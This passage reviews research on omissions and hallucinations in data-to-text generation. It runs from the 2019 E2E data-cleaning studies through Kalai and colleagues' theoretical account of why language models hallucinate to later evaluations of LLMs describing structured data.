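Noisy pairs do less damage when a generator is also trained on many accurate ones. In *A Good Sample is Hard to Find*, Kedzie and McKeown (2019) kept the original E2E data and added new pairs. They trained a simple generator and applied random noise to its internal state, which produced unusual sentences that often dropped or invented facts. They then used hand-written rules to give each sentence an MR that matched its content. After training on the original and new pairs together, the generator's errors on the original test set fell from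 115 to 0, even with greedy decoding. This study does not settle the question either, because the same rules labelled the new pairs and counted the errors, and the new pairs were both accurate and varied.

### Why the generators left facts out

Dušek and colleagues note that research on image captioning, machine translation and sports reports mostly describes additions. Earlier researchers attributed these to language priors, meaning that a model relies more on what it has learned about which words usually go together than on its input. Dušek and colleagues suggest that similar patterns could lead a model to skip a slot. They also point out that the test MRs are longer than the training MRs and that many use all eight attributes.

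Input length alone cannot explain the omissions, because TGen omitted almost nothing from the same long inputs after training on cleaned data. Omissions in the training texts are a simpler explanation, since repairing only those reduced TGen's omissions on the original test set from 178.8 to 19.0.

### A later test with a Transformer

Rieser and Dušek used the cleaned data again to study a newer kind of network in *AGGGEN* (Xu, Dušek and colleagues, 2021). The team built a generator that first orders and groups the facts, then writes a passage for each group. They compared it with a very small plain Transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models.

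On the cleaned test set, cleaned training data reduced AggGen's SER from 6.06% to 4.21%. The plain Transformer's SER rose slightly, from 8.35% to 9.02%. Its omissions fell from 5.71% to 4.56%, but additions rose from 2.13% to 3.15% and wrong values from 0.51% to 1.32%.

The study also confirms that testing on the original test set underestimates additions. The Transformer trained on the original data had an addition rate of 0.30% on that set and 2.13% on the cleaned one.

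Xu and colleagues do not explain why the Transformer failed to benefit. The additions that the cleaning script introduced may have contributed, and the Transformer had no reranker to filter out bad candidates. But TGen without a reranker improved from 10.31% to 1.72% on the same test set, so the lack of a reranker cannot be the whole explanation.

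## Later evidence from large language models

### A wider meaning for "hallucination"

Rieser's papers use "hallucination" only for additions. Today the word more often means a chatbot's false statement about the world, whether or not the user gave the chatbot a text to work from.

Ji, Lee and colleagues wrote *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) while the meaning of "hallucination" was shifting. They define it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content" and divide it into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. In one of their examples, the input is a hotel called Pickwick with a moderate price range, much like the inputs in the E2E data. Text that gives the hotel "a high price range" contains an intrinsic hallucination, and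 text that places it in San Diego contains an extrinsic one. In the 2019 experiment, the first would count as a wrong value and the second as an addition.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true, since the hotel may really be in San Diego. Ji and colleagues therefore distinguish faithfulness from factuality, though they note that some researchers treat the two as the same. The distinction is hardest to maintain in question answering, where the user may supply only a question. According to the survey, research on that task mostly treats world knowledge as the source, in which case an unfaithful answer is the same as a false one.

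Later papers often use "hallucination" in both senses. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) introduces hallucinations as "fluent yet false outputs" and then adopts a definition based on faithfulness. The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use it for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. That definition would exclude a true but unsupported remark about San Diego.

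Omissions do not fit well into any of these schemes. A text that leaves out the hotel's price doesn't contradict or invent anything, so it should not count as a hallucination under Ji and colleagues' definition. Yet their list of hallucination metrics includes a slot error rate that counts missing slots, and they call missing slot values a "hallucination phenomenon". A system can therefore appear to hallucinate less on such a metric just by omitting less.

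The survey cites *Semantic Noise Matters* once, for its method. It groups the paper with the study by Nie and colleagues as work that corrects the input data to match the reference texts, and lists this correction among ways to reduce hallucination. It does not mention that nearly all of the gain came from fewer omissions.

Ji and colleagues treat mismatched training data as a main cause of hallucination. Their leading example is the WikiBio dataset, which pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia article with the article's first sentence. 62% of those sentences contain information that is not in the box, so a generator trained on them may learn to add information. In the E2E dataset, by contrast, workers often left out information from the input. This difference may partly explain why research on other datasets mostly describes invented information. The survey also cites evidence that models hallucinate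 even when the training pairs match closely, so noise cannot be the only cause.

### Why accurate training data can still lead to false statements

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the resulting base model would make false statements even if every document were accurate. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

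The proof links generating statements to judging them.

1. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The model gives each statement a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to E.
2. Set the model a test in which half the statements come from accurate training text and half are errors picked at random. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.
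3. Suppose the model accepts some share of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least that share of what the model generates.
4. Suppose it also rejects some share of the valid text. If the model is well calibrated, about the same share of its own output falls below the threshold. Valid statements can fill at most |V|/|E| of that share, so errors must fill the rest.
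5. The two shares add up to twice the model's misclassification rate on the test, which gives

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers and one right one. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of real text above it. Pretraining tends to close this gap because, while it exists, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would help the model predict the training text better.

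The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model trained without the date cannot tell the right answer from a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a new question will concern a fact missing from the training data by using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. The method follows an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of them wrong.

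The theorem itself guarantees less than that. For N training examples, it subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the singleton rate, as well as δ and a small term that depends on the number of wrong answers. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

The second half of the paper covers training after pretraining and the tests developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the deduction is 9 points, so a model that is 80% confident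 would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering and should abstain.

The bound applies to calibrated base models, but the public mostly uses models that have had further training, which can make them less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, since a program could answer some questions using a database and a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. The singleton result assumes that facts are random and independent, which is truer of birthdays than of most knowledge. The paper shows that guessing improves scores under current grading rules, but it does not test whether models trained under different rules would make fewer false statements. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical".

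### Why this does not contradict the 2019 result

In the E2E task, every fact the generator needs is in the meaning representation (MR). To judge whether a sentence is valid, a model only has to compare it with the input, which it can learn to do. Its misclassification rate can then approach zero, in which case the bound no longer guarantees any errors, so TGen's near-perfect score after cleaning is compatible with the theorem.

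Accurate data also means different things in the two papers. Kalai and colleagues mean that the training statements are true, while Dušek and colleagues mean that each training text matches its input. Kalai and colleagues discuss errors in the training data under "garbage in, garbage out", but leave them out of the formal analysis because they expect them only to raise the model's error rate.

Kalai and colleagues complain that current tests give no credit to a model that leaves out a doubtful detail, whereas in the 2019 experiment leaving out details was the main fault. Both positions are reasonable, because the restaurant generator has the price in its input, while a chatbot asked for an obscure birthday may have no reliable information about it.

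However, a model can give a wrong answer even when the input contains the right one. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it returned 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the model, and note that language models receive text as multi-letter tokens, which makes counting letters harder.

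### Counting errors when the facts are in the input

The closest successor to the E2E evaluations is *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024), from Charles University in Prague. Kasner and Dušek downloaded new data from public sources so that the models could not have seen it during training. The models had to write weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health charts and descriptions of Wikidata entries, with 100 test inputs for each. They received no example texts, only an instruction to write a brief paragraph and add no extra information.

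They tested GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns. Crowd workers marked the errors word by word, and GPT-4 did the same separately. The workers found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the open models' texts, and GPT-4 found at least one in 89% to 94%. The table gives the average number of errors per text, with the workers' count first and GPT-4's second.

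| Model | Contradicts the data | Not checkable from the data | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1.57 / 2.79 | 1.25 / 0.91 | 3.18 / 3.90 |
| Mistral | 2.03 / 3.23 | 1.12 / 0.54 | 3.85 / 4.12 |
| Zephyr | 1.44 / 2.84 | 0.77 / 0.40 | 2.58 / 3.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 / 1.76 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 1.39 / 2.42 |

"Not checkable" corresponds roughly to additions, and contradictions to wrong values. Additions were especially common in the Wikidata descriptions, where the workers found 1.01 uncheckable statements per text and only 0.11 contradictions. The inputs for these descriptions were short lists of properties, the closest match to the E2E inputs. TGen, trained on the noisy E2E data, had made about one addition per hundred texts on the original test set. The comparison is loose, because the E2E script recognised only restaurant attributes and the workers could mark anything, but the counting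 method alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. TGen was trained only on restaurant descriptions, while a language model's training data covers most of the things it describes. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models sometimes favour such stored knowledge over the input.

The study cannot show whether omissions have become rarer, because it has no category for them. Some inputs run to thousands of tokens and the instruction asks for a brief paragraph, so the models have to leave out most of the data. This requires content selection, the task that cleaning had removed from the E2E data. Kasner and Dušek penalise an omission only if the remaining text is misleading, as when a text says that a phone sold in black, blue and grey "is available in black color", so a hockey report that omits the final score could count as error-free.

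The error counts are more reliable as averages than for single texts. GPT-4 and the workers each marked about 21% of the words as wrong, but they agreed on only 6%. Their error counts correlated at 0.52 for individual texts and 0.93 for domain averages. Two workers who judged the same texts did not agree much better on the details.

Newer models make fewer errors. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) repeated the test in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, with GPT-5.1 as the main judge. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.57 errors per text across the five domains, ranging from 0.12 on Wikidata entries to 1.05 on phones. Qwen3-8B, an open model about as large as those in the earlier study, averaged 1.32, compared with 3.6 to 4.1 for the older models with GPT-4 as the judge. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two studies used different judges.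 *Finding Errors in LLM Outputs*, a set of slides from ÚFAL, the institute where Kasner and Dušek did their study, also describes results as "better with newer LLMs", but worse in languages other than English.

Song and colleagues also checked how much of the input the texts covered, since a model can avoid errors by writing less. Several systems in the E2E Challenge had done this, making few additions but many omissions. On a sample of 60 inputs, the best small model that Song and colleagues trained covered more content than untrained models of the same size and made fewer errors overall, so its accuracy was not due to writing less. But the coverage measure does not count omissions, because no list specifies which facts each text needed to include.

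### How training data affects newer models

Many papers name poor data as a cause of hallucination without testing the claim. *Towards Typologically Aware Rescoring to Mitigate Unfaithfulness in Lower-Resource Languages* (2025), for example, cites an earlier survey when it calls a lack of good-quality data one of the main factors. Song and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they trained the same models on different data.

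They first fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3 models on about 40,000 pairs from WebNLG, which matches facts from an online database with descriptions written by people. These pairs covered different subjects from the five test domains. The model with 32 billion parameters then made fewer errors in four of the five domains. The model with 1.7 billion made more errors in four of them, and its errors per weather forecast rose from 6.10 to 16.66.

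Song and colleagues then trained the 32-billion-parameter model on two other datasets. KELM-Q1, whose texts were produced automatically and are probably noisy, led to more errors and lower coverage than WebNLG in most domains. Training on the E2E restaurant data led to about as few errors as training on WebNLG in some of the simpler domains, but coverage was "substantially lower".

This is the closest result to the 2019 finding in a large language model. The E2E texts often omit slots, and a model that learned from them covered less of its input. Song and colleagues cite the original E2E dataset but do not mention the cleaned version or attribute the low coverage to omissions in the data. The model may instead have learned to write short texts, because E2E inputs have at most eight attributes. Training the same model on each version of the dataset separately would distinguish between the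 two explanations.

In their main experiment, the large model wrote descriptions of inputs from the five domains, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on them. After this training, the small model made 0.05 uncheckable statements per text, down from 0.53 before. It still made 1.13 contradictions per text, while three much larger models made between 0.14 and 0.50. The drop in uncheckable statements is less certain than the contradiction counts, because human annotators agreed well on which statements contradicted the data but poorly on which were uncheckable.

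The experiment also bears on the question of accuracy and variety that the 2019 study left open. Increasing the number of real inputs from 100 to 500 per domain reduced errors, but the small model did better still when the researchers made many altered and smaller versions of the original 100. Song and colleagues suggest that the large model describes simpler inputs more faithfully. If so, the training data again became both more varied and more accurate, so the experiment cannot show which change mattered more.

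Even accurate training data can make a model less factual. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning a model on new information at first reduced hallucination and later increased it. A script that checks texts against their inputs would not detect this problem, because the new information can be correct.

### Rieser's work after the E2E studies

Rieser now leads research on bringing diverse viewpoints into large language models, according to Scottish AI's *Verena Rieser*. Her team at Google DeepMind is called VOICES, short for "Voices-of-all in alignment". Her profile at the Deep Learning Indaba still lists faithful data-to-text generation among her research topics.

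Rieser does not appear to have publicly linked the 2019 findings to hallucination in large language models. Kasner and Dušek cite the 2019 paper only for the point that human-written reference texts tend to be noisy and expensive to collect, which is one reason they evaluated their models without reference texts. The parallel between the E2E omissions and the low coverage in Song and colleagues' experiment is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither Rieser nor Song and colleagues draw it.
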